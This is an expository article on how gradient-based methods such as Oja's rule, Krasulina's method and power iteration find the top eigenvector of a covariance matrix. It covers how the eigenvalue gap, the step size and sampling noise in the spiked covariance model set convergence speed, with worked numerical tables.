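# How gradient steps on a quadratic objective find the top eigenvector, and how the eigenvalue gap sets the pace

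## The objective, its eigenvectors and the measure of alignment

A symmetric matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the direction it stretches most is its top eigenvector. Many problems in statistics and signal processing involve finding it. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to summarise data with many variables, uses the top eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix as the main axis along which the data vary. In signal processing, the top eigenvector is often the starting point for solving a harder problem. *Landscape Correspondence of Empirical and Population Risks in the Eigendecomposition Problem* (Li, Tang and Wakin, 2021) lists matrix completion, which fills in a matrix from a few of its entries, as one example. A simple family of methods finds the top eigenvector by starting with a random vector, moving it a small step uphill on a quadratic function,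 rescaling it to its old length, and repeating.

The task is to find a unit vector w that maximises ½wᵀAw, where A is a symmetric d × d matrix. Without the limit on length, the problem would usually have no solution, since doubling w quadruples the objective. As Boumal points out in the textbook chapter *Simple examples*, fixing the length loses nothing, because scaling w does not change the ratio wᵀAw/wᵀw.

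Often A is not available, only a stream of samples x with covariance A. If the data have mean zero, A is the average of xxᵀ, and wᵀAw is the variance of the data along w. *Streaming PCA* (Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar, 2026) poses the task this way to save memory, since for d = 10,000 the matrix has 100 million entries, while w has 10,000. When the mean is not zero, the paper uses the difference of two consecutive samples, scaled by 1/√2, in place of a single sample to cancel the mean.

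### Eigenvectors, overlap and gap

An eigenvector of A is a non-zero vector v that A only scales, so Av = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1. We label them v₁ to v_d in order of decreasing eigenvalue, so λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue and v₁ is the top eigenvector.

The 2×2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, with unit eigenvectors v₁ = (0.707, 0.707) and v₂ = (0.707, −0.707). It turns any vector that is not a multiple of v₁ or v₂, as well as stretching it. For example, it sends (1, 0) to (2, 1), which points closer to v₁ than (1, 0) does. If this matrix is the covariance of two measurements, each has variance 2 and they tend to rise and fall together. The direction of that shared movement is v₁.

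The overlap ρ = wᵀv₁ measures alignment. It is the cosine of the angle between w and v₁, and since −v₁ is as good an answer as v₁, only its absolute value counts. In a real run v₁ is the unknown, so nobody can compute ρ directly. What one can compute, given A or enough samples, is the Rayleigh quotient R = wᵀAw, which is twice the objective. If w = c₁v₁ + … + c_dv_d, then

R = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λ_dc_d²,

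and the squared coefficients add up to 1. So R is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and it reaches λ₁ only when all the weight sits on the largest one. The coefficient c₁ is the overlap.

The gap g = λ₁ − λ₂ connects the two measures. Because R is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, λ₁ − R ≥ g(1 − ρ²), so a value of R near λ₁ guarantees a good overlap only if λ₁ − R is small compared with g. In the example, g is 2 and the relative gap g/λ₁ is 2/3, which is large. If the eigenvalues were 3 and 2.99, v₂ would have a Rayleigh quotient within a third of a per cent of the maximum but an overlap of zero.

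Here are five positions of w for the example matrix, from v₂ to v₁. The last column gives the steepness of the objective along the sphere.

| w | Overlap ρ | Rayleigh quotient R | Slope along the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.707, −0.707) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.714, −0.700) | 0.01 | 1.0002 | 0.02 |
| (1, 0) | 0.707 | 2 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.990 | 2.96 | 0.28 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 3 | 0 |

### A sphere with no false peaks

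The slope in the table comes from the gradient. The gradient of ½wᵀAw is Aw, but part of Aw points along w and only changes its length, which the rescaling undoes. Subtracting that part leaves Aw − Rw, the uphill direction on the sphere. This is zero exactly when Aw = Rw, that is, when w is an eigenvector. In *Line-Search Algorithms on Manifolds*, Absil, Mahony and Sepulchre (2007) prove this equivalence and classify the stationary points. They minimise instead of maximising and number the eigenvalues from the smallest up, so their v₁ is the bottom eigenvector, and their results for it apply here to the top one.

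Their argument for the classification is short. Stand at an eigenvector v_i whose eigenvalue is below λ₁, and tilt a little towards v₁ by taking v_i + tv₁ and rescaling. The Rayleigh quotient becomes

R = λ_i + (λ₁ − λ_i) · t²/(1 + t²),

which is larger than λ_i for every t other than zero. So v_i is not a peak, not even a local one. A tilt towards an eigenvector with a smaller eigenvalue lowers R by the same formula. The eigenvectors in between are therefore saddles, places from which the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, and those with the smallest eigenvalue are minima. With eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1 in three dimensions, the sphere has peaks at ±v₁, mountain passes at ±v₂ and hollows at ±v₃.

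This matters because the problem is not convex, and a climber on a non-convex surface can usually get stuck on a minor summit. Here there is none. One can also see directly why the uphill direction leads to the right place. Its component along v₁ is

v₁ᵀ(Aw − Rw) = ρ(λ₁ − R).

Since R is below λ₁ everywhere except at a top eigenvector, this component has the same sign as ρ. It pulls w towards v₁ when the overlap ρ is positive and towards −v₁ when it is negative. Away from ±v₁, the pull vanishes only on the equator, where ρ = 0. In *Efficient Optimization on the Euclidean Sphere*, Wang, Zarifis and Diakonikolas (2026) build a general theory of optimisation on the sphere around this kind of alignment between the gradient and the target. For the eigenvector problem, their alignment constant scales with the square root of g/(λ₁ − λ_d), the gap divided by the full range of the eigenvalues. They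 also note that a uniformly random start lies off the equator with probability one.

A start very close to the equator is still a poor one, so it helps to know how flat the surface gets near its stationary points. Li and colleagues show that wherever the slope along the sphere is at most 0.2g, either the surface curves downward in every direction with curvature at least 0.3g, as it does around a peak, or it curves upward by at least that much in some direction, which a run can follow to escape. They also show that this holds when an estimate from data replaces A, provided the estimate's slopes and curvatures differ from the true ones by no more than a small fixed fraction of the gap. All these thresholds shrink in proportion to g. A small gap creates no false peaks, but it makes the pass at v₂ so flat that a run can stay near it for a long time.

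### What a random start looks like in many dimensions

If w is drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, its squared coefficients along v₁ to v_d add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The typical overlap with v₁ is therefore about 1/√d, or about 0.1 for d = 100, 0.01 for d = 10,000, and 0.001 for d = 1,000,000. At an overlap of 0.01, the angle between w and v₁ is 89.4 degrees.

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the full distribution of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions. The angle's deviation from 90 degrees, in radians and multiplied by √(d − 2), approaches a standard normal variable as d grows, and the fit is already close at d = 5. For d = 10,000, about 8 starts in 100 have an overlap below 0.001, a tenth of the typical size, and only about one in two million has an overlap above 0.05. Redrawing until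 the overlap exceeds 0.1 is hopeless, because the chance on each draw is around 10⁻²³.

The start is hard because the pull towards v₁ is proportional to the overlap ρ. At ρ = 0.01 the slope's component along v₁, ρ(λ₁ − R), is a hundredth of the distance left to climb. For a general matrix the total slope at such a point can be large, but nearly all of it points towards other eigenvectors. If the algorithm sees one sample at a time, random error in each step can also swamp so weak a pull. The escape is the rise of the overlap from about 1/√d to a value that does not shrink as d grows, and it takes up most of a high-dimensional run. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) studied a broad class of problems, including PCA, in which an algorithm must find one hidden direction from a stream of samples.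 They proved that, outside the easiest cases, almost all of the data goes into reaching a first non-trivial overlap, and the descent after that is quick. The search is short if the average loss slopes at the equator, where the overlap is zero, and longer if the loss is flat there to first order, as it is for PCA.

### The spiked covariance model

To say anything exact about the escape one needs a particular A, and most of the theory uses the same one. In the spiked covariance model

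A = I + θ²v₁v₁ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and θ measures the strength of the signal. Dey (2026), in *The Phase Transition in Online PCA*, credits the model to the statistician Iain Johnstone, who introduced it in 2001. The top eigenvalue is 1 + θ² and all the others equal 1, so the gap is θ² and the relative gap is θ²/(1 + θ²). A sample is easy to generate: add independent standard normal noise to every coordinate, then add θzv₁, where z is one more standard normal number. Dörnemann and Paul (2024), in *Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models*, describe the general version, in which a few signal directions stand out from noise that is equally strong in every direction.

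Under this model, substituting A into the Rayleigh quotient gives R = 1 + θ²ρ², so the objective depends on w only through the overlap ρ. It has no saddles, and it is smallest everywhere on the equator, where ρ = 0. With θ = 1 and d = 10,000, a typical random start has R = 1.0001, while the maximum is 2. A single sample is little better as a guess, because its length is about 100 and its component along v₁ is about 1.4, which gives an overlap with v₁ of about 0.014.

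In the spiked model, all eigenvalues below the first are equal, so no other direction is almost as strong as v₁. Real covariance matrices often have several large eigenvalues close together. The model is good for studying the start of a run, but less good for studying how a small gap affects the run later.

### Where the method comes from

Karl Pearson introduced PCA in 1901, and Harold Hotelling developed it independently in the 1930s. The step-by-step method has a separate origin, in models of nerve cells. Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, is the hypothesis that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, applied it to a neuron whose output is the weighted sum xᵀw of its inputs. Under the plain Hebbian rule the weights grow without limit, so Oja divided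 them by their overall length after each change. The paper's physiological reason for this is that the synapses of one neuron compete for limited resources such as receptor molecules, membrane area and energy.

For small steps, Oja showed, the average behaviour of this neuron follows the equation

dw/dt = Aw − (wᵀAw)w,

where A is the correlation matrix of the inputs. The right-hand side is the uphill direction on the sphere, Aw − Rw, although Oja arrived at it from synapses and not from an objective. If the largest eigenvalue has only one eigenvector direction, the solution tends to v₁ from any start with positive overlap and to −v₁ from any start with negative overlap. Oja's example was an early relative of the spiked model: the inputs are a fixed unit vector plus noise of equal strength in every direction, and the weights turn into a copy of the fixed vector. The neuron becomes a filter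 tuned to the signal. For a step size that stays constant, the conclusion about the neuron itself holds only "neglecting statistical fluctuations", as Oja put it. With a handful of inputs and small steps that is a mild condition. With ten thousand inputs and a starting overlap of 0.01, the fluctuations are a large part of the problem.

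## Choosing the update and predicting its speed without noise

If A itself is available, the updates have no sampling noise and we can work out the whole run by hand. When the steps are small, the same calculation gives the average motion of a run on samples, so it is also the baseline for judging how much noise degrades performance.

### From a gradient step to Oja's rule

An uphill step of size η along the gradient Aw takes w to w + ηAw, or (I + ηA)w. Dividing by the new length brings the vector back to the sphere:

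w ← (I + ηA)w / ‖(I + ηA)w‖.

When only samples are available, x(xᵀw) stands in for Aw, because xxᵀ averages to A. The result is Oja's algorithm.

For small η one can do without the division. Since w has length 1, the squared length after the gradient step is 1 + 2ηR + η²‖Aw‖². Dividing by the length therefore amounts to multiplying by 1 − ηR, apart from terms in η². Multiplying out and dropping those terms leaves

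w ← w + η(Aw − Rw),

a step along the uphill direction on the sphere. With a single sample x and the output y = xᵀw, it becomes

w ← w + ηy(x − yw).

Oja published this rule in 1982 and described the term −yw as an internal feedback that holds back growth. Chou and Wang (2019) explain in *ODE-Inspired Analysis for the Biological Version of Oja's Rule* why the simplification matters for a model of a neuron. Computing the length of w at one connection would require the strength of every other connection. Under the simplified rule, each connection's update uses only its own input, its own strength and the neuron's output.

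For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), we can compare the rescaled gradient step with Oja's original rule. The starting vector w = (1, 0) has an overlap of 0.707 with the top eigenvector. With η = 0.1, the gradient step gives (1.2, 0.1), which rescales to (0.997, 0.083) and has an overlap of 0.763. Oja's rule gives (1, 0.1), which has a length of 1.005 and an overlap of 0.774 after correcting for length. At η = 0.01, the two overlaps differ by only about 0.0001.

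### What goes wrong without rescaling

The step w + ηAw is the plain Hebbian rule, and its weights keep growing. MIT lecture slides show why. For a neuron with output y, the squared length of w changes at a rate proportional to y², which is never negative.

The growing length of w does not affect its direction, however. I + ηA is a linear map, so a longer w gives a proportionally longer result. Rescaling at every step therefore gives the same vector as rescaling once at the end, which *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026) sets as an exercise. Without rescaling along the way, though, w can become too large to store. With η = 0.1 and eigenvalues close to 1, its length grows by 10 per cent a step and passes the largest single-precision number, about 3 × 10³⁸, after some 930 steps. A run with a small eigenvalue gap can need thousands of steps. Rescaling every hundred steps would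 be enough to prevent the overflow.

Oja's original rule controls the length by itself, but only under conditions. For small steps the squared length follows

d‖w‖²/dt = 2(wᵀAw)(1 − ‖w‖²),

which pulls the length back to 1 as long as wᵀAw is positive. Tsuzuki and Ohki (2025), in *Global Convergence of Oja's Component Flow for General Square Matrices*, give an example where it is negative. If A has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and w points along the second eigenvector with a length slightly above 1, the length increases and never comes back. They recommend periodic rescaling. Adding a multiple of I to A, large enough to make every eigenvalue positive, also removes the instability, and it leaves the motion on the sphere unchanged because Aw and Rw both gain the same multiple of w.

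Even when all the eigenvalues are positive, a finite step size can make the iteration diverge if the starting vector is too long. With λ₁ = 3 and η = 0.1, an iteration starting at 3v₁ moves to −4.2v₁, then to about 16.8v₁, and diverges. Starting with a vector of length 1 avoids this.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Implicitly Normalized Online PCA*, propose an update that also uses the length of w. In the notation used here, it is w ← w + η(Aw/‖w‖ − w). Without noise, the length of w moves towards the Rayleigh quotient of the current direction, so at the end of a run it equals λ₁. A short vector turns faster than a long one because the factor 1/‖w‖ enlarges the gradient part of the step. In their experiments on streaming data, the method learned as quickly at the start as Oja's algorithm with a large step size, and finished as accurately as Oja's algorithm with a much smaller one.

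### The ratio of two components

To see how fast w turns, write it in eigenvector coordinates, w = c₁v₁ + … + c_dv_d. The matrix I + ηA multiplies cᵢ by 1 + ηλᵢ, and rescaling then divides every coefficient by the same number, so it cancels from any ratio. Each step therefore multiplies the ratio of component i to component 1 by

(1 + ηλᵢ)/(1 + ηλ₁).

After k steps, the ratio is its starting value times the k-th power of this factor. If A has no negative eigenvalues, as with any covariance matrix, the factor lies between 0 and 1 for every i with λᵢ < λ₁, whatever the step size.

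As η grows, the factor falls towards λᵢ/λ₁, the factor for power iteration. *EigenGame* (Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) accordingly describes power iteration as Oja's algorithm with an infinite step size. At finite η, a gradient step is exactly power iteration on A + I/η, because I + ηA = η(A + I/η). Adding I/η raises every eigenvalue by 1/η, so the differences between eigenvalues stay the same but become smaller relative to the eigenvalues themselves. This slows the turning towards the top eigenvector.

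*Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning* (2013) reaches the same conclusion by finding the step size that raises the Rayleigh quotient most in one step. After a step, the Rayleigh quotient is an average of the eigenvalues with weights proportional to cᵢ²(λᵢ + 1/η)². Lowering 1/η towards zero moves weight to the larger eigenvalues, so the best positive step size is infinite. Power iteration is thus gradient ascent with the best step size at every step.

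Subtracting a constant from the eigenvalues can speed up convergence further. If every eigenvalue except the first equals 1, multiplying by A − I once turns any vector that has a non-zero overlap with v₁ into a multiple of v₁. Choosing this constant requires knowing the rest of the spectrum, but faster methods for small gaps use approximate versions of this idea.

Power iteration converges to the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. With eigenvalues 1 and −2, this is the bottom eigenvector, and the iterate flips sign at every step. *Generalized power method for sparse principal component analysis* (2008) treats power iteration as maximising ½wᵀAw on the sphere, so it first shifts the matrix if it has negative eigenvalues. A gradient step already includes a shift of 1/η, and for eigenvalues 1 and −2 it finds the top eigenvector at any η below 2.

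The second drawback appears when A is not known exactly. With a single sample, x(xᵀw) is a multiple of x, so power iteration would replace w with the newest data point. A finite η keeps most of w. Alimisis and Vandereycken (2022), in *Geodesic Convexity of the Symmetric Eigenvalue Problem*, report a milder form of the same effect. When random errors disturb the products Aw, power iteration does better at the start, but steepest descent on the sphere ends closer to the answer.

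### The spherical-gradient and Krasulina versions

Instead of following the full gradient Aw, one can follow the spherical gradient Aw − Rw and then rescale. It may seem that the rescaling makes the subtraction pointless, but the two methods take steps of different sizes. Collecting the terms in w gives

w + η(Aw − Rw) = (1 − ηR) · (w + η′Aw), with η′ = η/(1 − ηR).

When ηR is below 1, the spherical step is an ordinary step with the larger step size η′. In the two-dimensional example, with R = 2 and η = 0.1, η′ is 0.125. At ηR = 1, the terms in w cancel and the spherical step is exactly power iteration.

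Beyond that point the spherical step subtracts a constant from the eigenvalues, and it can overshoot. Close to v₁, where R is almost λ₁, the step multiplies component i by 1 − η(λ₁ − λᵢ). If η exceeds 2/(λ₁ − λ_d), this multiplier is below −1 for the smallest eigenvalue, so that component grows when it should shrink. The example matrix has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so the limit is η = 1. From (0.6, 0.8), where the overlap is 0.990, a spherical step with η = 2 lowers the overlap to 0.933, while an ordinary step with the same η raises it to 0.998.

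This limit agrees with the curvature of the objective on the sphere. Alimisis and Vandereycken prove that the curvature of −wᵀAw is at most 2(λ₁ − λ_d). The objective used here has an extra factor of ½, so its bound is λ₁ − λ_d, and the usual safe step size for steepest descent is 1/(λ₁ − λ_d).

Gemp and colleagues had the same problem in mind when they recommended leaving out the subtraction of Rw, which they call the projection. Their EigenGame algorithm finds several eigenvectors at once. On a 50 × 50 matrix whose eigenvalues fell exponentially from 1000 to 1, it did better without the projection, and they suspected that instability near the optimum was the reason. This is plausible because their gradient carries a factor of 2, so the step size limit for the first eigenvector is about 0.001, the largest of their candidate values.

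Krasulina's method, from 1969, is the spherical step without rescaling:

w ← w + η(Aw − Rw), where R = wᵀAw/‖w‖².

Balsubramani, Dasgupta and Freund (2015), in *The Fast Convergence of Incremental PCA*, point out that Krasulina's update is gradient ascent on the Rayleigh quotient R, with samples in place of A. Because R does not depend on the length of w, multiplying w by a constant multiplies the whole update by the same constant, so w passes through the same directions whether or not a run rescales it. Each step is perpendicular to w, so the length can only grow, by an amount of order η² per step. Oja's original rule omits the division by ‖w‖², which lets it correct its own length.

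| Name | Update | Factor on component i, before rescaling | Length of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Hebbian rule | w + ηAw | 1 + ηλᵢ | grows without limit |
| Oja's algorithm | w + ηAw, then rescale | 1 + ηλᵢ | 1 |
| Oja's original rule | w + η(Aw − (wᵀAw)w) | 1 + η(λᵢ − wᵀAw) | near 1 for small η and positive wᵀAw |
| Krasulina's method | w + η(Aw − Rw) | 1 + η(λᵢ − R) | creeps up |
| Spherical gradient | w + η(Aw − Rw), then rescale | 1 + η(λᵢ − R) | 1 |
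| Power iteration | Aw, then rescale | λᵢ | 1 |

Papers use these names inconsistently. "Oja's rule" can mean the second or the third row, and Gemp and colleagues note that some authors call the fifth row Krasulina's algorithm. Mixing up the names matters little at small step sizes. *Averaging Stochastic Gradient Descent on Riemannian Manifolds* (2018) proves that the rescaled gradient step, Oja's original rule and the spherical step agree up to terms of order η². With noisy samples from the spiked model, Dey found the same sample requirement and the same final overlap for the ordinary and spherical versions. If A is known and has no negative eigenvalues, power iteration is the simplest choice and has no step size to set. For a stream of samples, the second row is the natural default.

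### Counting steps in ten thousand dimensions

In one example, d = 10,000, the top eigenvalue is 1 + g, and all the others are 1. A typical random start has ρ = 0.01, so the part of w perpendicular to v₁ is about 100 times as long as the part along it. Because the other eigenvalues are equal, each step multiplies this ratio by (1 + η)/(1 + η(1 + g)). The ratio must fall to 1 for w to have equal weight on v₁ and the rest, which corresponds to ρ = 0.707.

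With η = 0.1 and g = 1, the factor is 1.1/1.2, so it takes ln(100)/ln(1.2/1.1) = 4.605/0.0870, or about 53 steps. With g = 0.01, the factor is 1.1/1.101, which is much closer to 1, so it takes about 5,070 steps. For the same two gaps, power iteration has factors of 1/2 and 1/1.01.

| Method | Target overlap | Steps for g = 1 | Steps for g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1 | 0.707 | 53 | 5,070 |
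| η = 0.1 | 0.99 | 76 | 7,210 |
| Power iteration | 0.707 | 7 | 463 |
| Power iteration | 0.99 | 10 | 659 |

The spherical step with η = 0.1 reaches an overlap of 0.707 in about 48 steps for g = 1 and about 4,600 for g = 0.01. It is slightly faster than the ordinary step because its effective step size is larger.

When the gap is small, a simple formula gives the count for a typical random start:

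steps to equal weight ≈ (1/η + λ₁) · ln(d)/(2g).

The number of steps scales as 1/g, so a gap 100 times smaller takes about 100 times as many steps. It grows only logarithmically with the dimension, so going from 10,000 dimensions to 100 million doubles it. The step size matters a great deal while 1/η is much larger than λ₁, but hardly at all once 1/η is much smaller than λ₁. At η = 1/λ₁ and g = 0.01, the run takes about 930 steps, twice as many as power iteration, so increasing η further can at most halve the count.

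Chou and Wang studied how running time depends on the dimension because the human retina has about 100 million light receptors and adapts to new conditions within seconds. A learning rule whose running time grew in proportion to the number of inputs would be too slow to explain this. They proved that the running time of Oja's original rule, on noisy samples from a random start, depends on the dimension only through logarithms. Their samples have length 1, though, so the eigenvalues add up to 1. For data like the spiked model, the gap then shrinks roughly as 1/d, and the running time therefore still depends on the dimension through the gap.

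### The growth law for the overlap

When the steps are small, one can treat the run as continuous, with time t equal to η times the number of steps. The update then becomes Oja's equation, dw/dt = Aw − Rw, which in eigenvector coordinates reads

dcᵢ/dt = (λᵢ − R)cᵢ.

Each component grows if its eigenvalue is above the current Rayleigh quotient and shrinks if it is below. For the first component this gives the growth law

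d log|ρ|/dt = λ₁ − R.

The Rayleigh quotient is the same for all components and cancels from their ratios, so cᵢ/c₁ shrinks as e^(−(λ₁ − λᵢ)t) at all times. The solution is the starting vector multiplied by the matrix exponential e^(tA) and rescaled. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) gives a closed formula for a matrix of vectors that move together. For a single vector, that formula also gives the direction e^(tA)w(0).

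Since R cannot exceed λ₁, the overlap never falls in absolute value. The ordinary update never reduces it either, at any step size, if A is positive semidefinite (has no negative eigenvalues). The gradient step multiplies the component along v₁ by 1 + ηλ₁ and no other component by more than that, so the vector's length grows by at most the same factor, and normalizing cannot reduce |ρ|. The spherical step can reduce the overlap when η is large, as the fall from 0.990 to 0.933 showed.

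The law also bounds the running time. Since λ₁ − R is at least g(1 − ρ²), the ratio ρ²/(1 − ρ²) grows at least as fast as e^(2gt). From a typical random start this ratio is about 1/d, so w reaches equal weight on v₁ and the rest within a time of about ln(d)/(2g), which explains the time of order log(d)/g. The bound is exact if all the other eigenvalues are equal, as in the spiked model, and otherwise the run is quicker. Balsubramani and colleagues found the same expression for learning from samples, where the expected gain in ρ² per step is 2ηρ²(λ₁ − R) minus a noise term of order η². *Near-Optimal Stochastic Approximation for Online Principal Component Estimation* (2016) counts the samples in a noisy run in units of 1/(−log(1 − ηg)), which for small steps is about 1/(ηg), the same time scale as without noise.

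If ρ is exactly zero, each step multiplies zero by 1 + ηλ₁ and gets zero, so the run never moves towards v₁. It converges instead to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue among those present in its start. Tsuzuki and Ohki prove that such starts are exceptional even for nonsymmetric matrices, with the flow converging exponentially from almost every start.

A random start avoids the equator with probability 1, but a start taken from the data may not. Balsubramani and colleagues construct an example in which each sample lies along one of d coordinate axes, and the axis with the most variance, v₁, appears with a small probability p. If the first sample is used as the start, it lies on another axis with probability 1 − p. Neither Oja's algorithm nor Krasulina's method ever leaves that axis, because a sample perpendicular to w does not change w and a sample along w does not change its direction.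 Even if the start is an average of up to 1/p samples, there is a substantial chance that it has no component along v₁.

Rounding errors often introduce a tiny overlap with the top eigenvector when A is not diagonal. An overlap of 10⁻¹⁶ would take a time of about 37/g to reach equal weight, eight times as long as from ρ = 0.01, so a random start is faster than relying on rounding errors.

### Early growth and late growth

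In the first example, the gap set the speed throughout because all but one of the eigenvalues were equal. Now let the eigenvalues be 2, 1.99, and 1 for all the others, again in 10,000 dimensions, and let w start with components of 0.01 along v₁ and 0.02 along v₂. The gap is 0.01, but both top eigenvalues are about 1 above the rest.

In continuous time the three parts of w are proportional to 0.01e^(2t), 0.02e^(1.99t) and 0.99975e^t. Rescaling to length 1 gives the following run.

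| Time | Overlap ρ | Share of squared length in the plane of v₁ and v₂ | Rayleigh quotient R | Growth rate λ₁ − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.05% | 1.0005 | 0.9995 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 2.6% | 1.026 | 0.974 |
| 4 | 0.353 | 58% | 1.579 | 0.421 |
| 6 | 0.466 | 98.7% | 1.979 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.484 | 100% | 1.992 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.805 | 100% | 1.996 | 0.004 |
| 300 | 0.995 | 100% | 1.9999 | 0.0001 |

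At the start R is close to 1, the average eigenvalue, so the overlap grows by a factor of almost e per unit of time. The second eigenvalue barely affects this stage. If it were 1.9999, the first three rows would look almost the same. By about time 4 the vector has reached the plane of the top two eigenvectors, and the early growth is over.

Once w is in the plane of v₁ and v₂, it still has nearly its starting mixture of the two, one part v₁ to two parts v₂, so its overlap with v₁ is about 1/√5, or 0.45. The Rayleigh quotient R is now between 1.99 and 2, and the growth rate λ₁ − R is g(1 − ρ²), which is below 0.01. The ratio of the second component to the first is 2e^(−0.01t), which falls to 1 at time 69 and to 0.1 at time 300, where ρ is 0.995. If the second eigenvalue were 1.9999, the ratio would take until time 30,000 to reach 0.1.

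Early growth therefore depends on how far λ₁ is above the average eigenvalue, and late growth on how far it is above λ₂. The bound ln(d)/(2g) does not separate these two phases, and it is pessimistic here. It gives 460 units of time to reach ρ = 0.707, but the run takes 69. The height of the plateau depends on the random starting point. If the two starting components were swapped, w would enter the plane at an overlap of about 0.89 and reach 0.995 by time 161.

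A larger step size shortens both stages in roughly the same proportion. Power iteration gets most of w into the plane in 6 steps and then needs about 600 to reach an overlap of 0.995. The ordinary update with η = 0.1 needs about 3,600.

The Rayleigh quotient converges sooner than the vector. In the plane its error is g(1 − ρ²), the small gap times the square of the remaining misalignment, so it falls as e^(−2gt) while the misalignment falls as e^(−gt). For power iteration, *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* gives the eigenvalue's convergence rate as (λ₂/λ₁)^(2k), twice as fast as the eigenvector's. At time 10 the estimate of λ₁ is within 0.4 per cent of the true value, but the angle between w and v₁ is still 61 degrees.

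## Getting away from a random start with noisy samples

With a known matrix, a gap of 1 and a step size of 0.1, a random vector in 10,000 dimensions needed 53 steps to reach an overlap of 0.707. If each step uses one random sample in place of the matrix, the same step size leaves the overlap near its starting value of about 0.01, however long the run lasts. The step size has to be below 0.0002, and even at the best value the run needs about 92,000 samples. These figures come from Dey's July 2026 analysis of Oja's algorithm in the spiked covariance model, with a random start and a fixed step size η = δ/d.

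### What one sample does to the overlap

Let a = xᵀv₁ be the component of the sample x along the hidden direction, and let y = xᵀw be its component along the current vector. The step w + (δ/d)yx changes the overlap from ρ to ρ + (δ/d)ay, and rescaling then divides it by the new length of w.

The average of ay is v₁ᵀAw, which is (1 + θ²)ρ, so the step itself raises the overlap by δ(1 + θ²)ρ/d on average. The squared length after the step is

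1 + (2δ/d)y² + (δ/d)²y²‖x‖².

The last term has d² in its denominator and looks negligible. But x has d coordinates, each with a variance of about 1, so ‖x‖² is close to d. The last term is therefore about δ²y²/d, as large a power of 1/d as the term before it. The average of y² is the Rayleigh quotient, 1 + θ²ρ². Dividing by the length thus multiplies the overlap by about 1 − (δ + δ²/2)(1 + θ²ρ²)/d. Combining the two changes gives Dey's recursion:

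ρ ← (1 + α/d)ρ − βρ³/d + noise, with α = δ(θ² − δ/2) and β = δθ²(1 + δ/2).

While the overlap is small, the ρ³ term is negligible and α sets the speed. The first part of α, δθ², is the growth near the equator when the matrix is known. The second part, δ²/2, is the loss from sampling. Suppose θ = 1, δ = 1 and d = 10,000. Each sample has a length of about 100, so the step adds a vector of length about 0.01 to w, nearly all of it in directions unrelated to v₁. This lengthens w by about 0.005 per cent, and rescaling shrinks every component by that much, including the one along v₁. The signal raises that component by 0.01 per cent, so sampling removes half of the gain. Doubling δ would double the gain but quadruple the loss.

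The ρ³ term slows the growth as w aligns with v₁. An aligned w has a larger output y, so the steps lengthen it more and rescaling shrinks it more. With a known matrix, β would be δθ², and growth would stop only at ρ = 1. The additional δ/2 in β again comes from sampling, whose effect grows with the Rayleigh quotient.

The noise term has mean zero, and its standard deviation in one step is about δ√(1 + θ²)/d, or 0.00014 in the example. The average gain at ρ = 0.01 is 0.0000005, nearly 300 times smaller, so at first the overlap moves like a random walk. The growth eventually dominates because it compounds, while the random changes mostly cancel.

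### The step-size limit, the threshold and the plateau

If δ is greater than 2θ², α is negative and the average change shrinks the overlap. Dey proves that in this case the overlap tends to zero as d grows, no matter how many samples the run uses. With θ = 1, δ = 3 and d = 10,000, the overlap in the recursion stays at around 0.024, where the noise and the shrinkage balance.

Below the limit, the overlap grows by a factor of e every d/α samples. To rise from about 1/√d to a value that does not depend on d, it has to grow by a factor of √d. The number of samples this takes is

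n* = d·log(d)/(2α) = d·log(d)/(δ(2θ² − δ)),

where log is the natural logarithm. Dey proves that this count is a threshold. As d grows, a run that stops at any fixed fraction below n* ends with an overlap that tends to zero, while a run that goes on to any fixed fraction above n* escapes.

The count is smallest at δ = θ², where sampling removes exactly half of the growth and n* = d·log(d)/θ⁴. Step sizes equally far above and below this value need the same number of samples. With θ = 1, both δ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5 need a third more than the minimum. They do not end equally well, however, because the growth stops when βρ² has risen to α, at an overlap of

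ρ* = √((θ² − δ/2)/(θ²(1 + δ/2))).

For θ = 1 this is 0.77 at δ = 0.5 but only 0.38 at δ = 1.5, so it is better to choose δ too small than too large. At a fixed step size, more samples cannot raise the overlap above ρ*. The plateau approaches 1 only as δ approaches zero, and then n* goes to infinity.

With the step size that escapes fastest, the overlap plateaus at 1/√(2 + θ²), which is never above 0.71. This plateau falls as the signal gets stronger because a stronger signal allows a larger step, which brings in more noise. At θ = 2, the fastest escape uses δ = 4 and ends at an overlap of only 0.41. Getting an accurate answer therefore requires lowering the step size after the escape.

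Dey tested the theory with simulations at six dimensions from 500 to 10,000, with 100 runs for each combination of d, θ and δ. Each run continued to 3n*. The median overlap rose from near zero around n* and levelled off at ρ*. The rise was closer to n* in higher dimensions. These are the values of n* and ρ* for d = 10,000.

| θ | δ | Samples to the threshold, n* | Plateau ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 484,755 | 0.95 |
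| 1 | 0.2 | 255,843 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 109,647 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 92,103 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 116,587 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 59,041 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 20,744 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1 | 13,158 | 0.76 |

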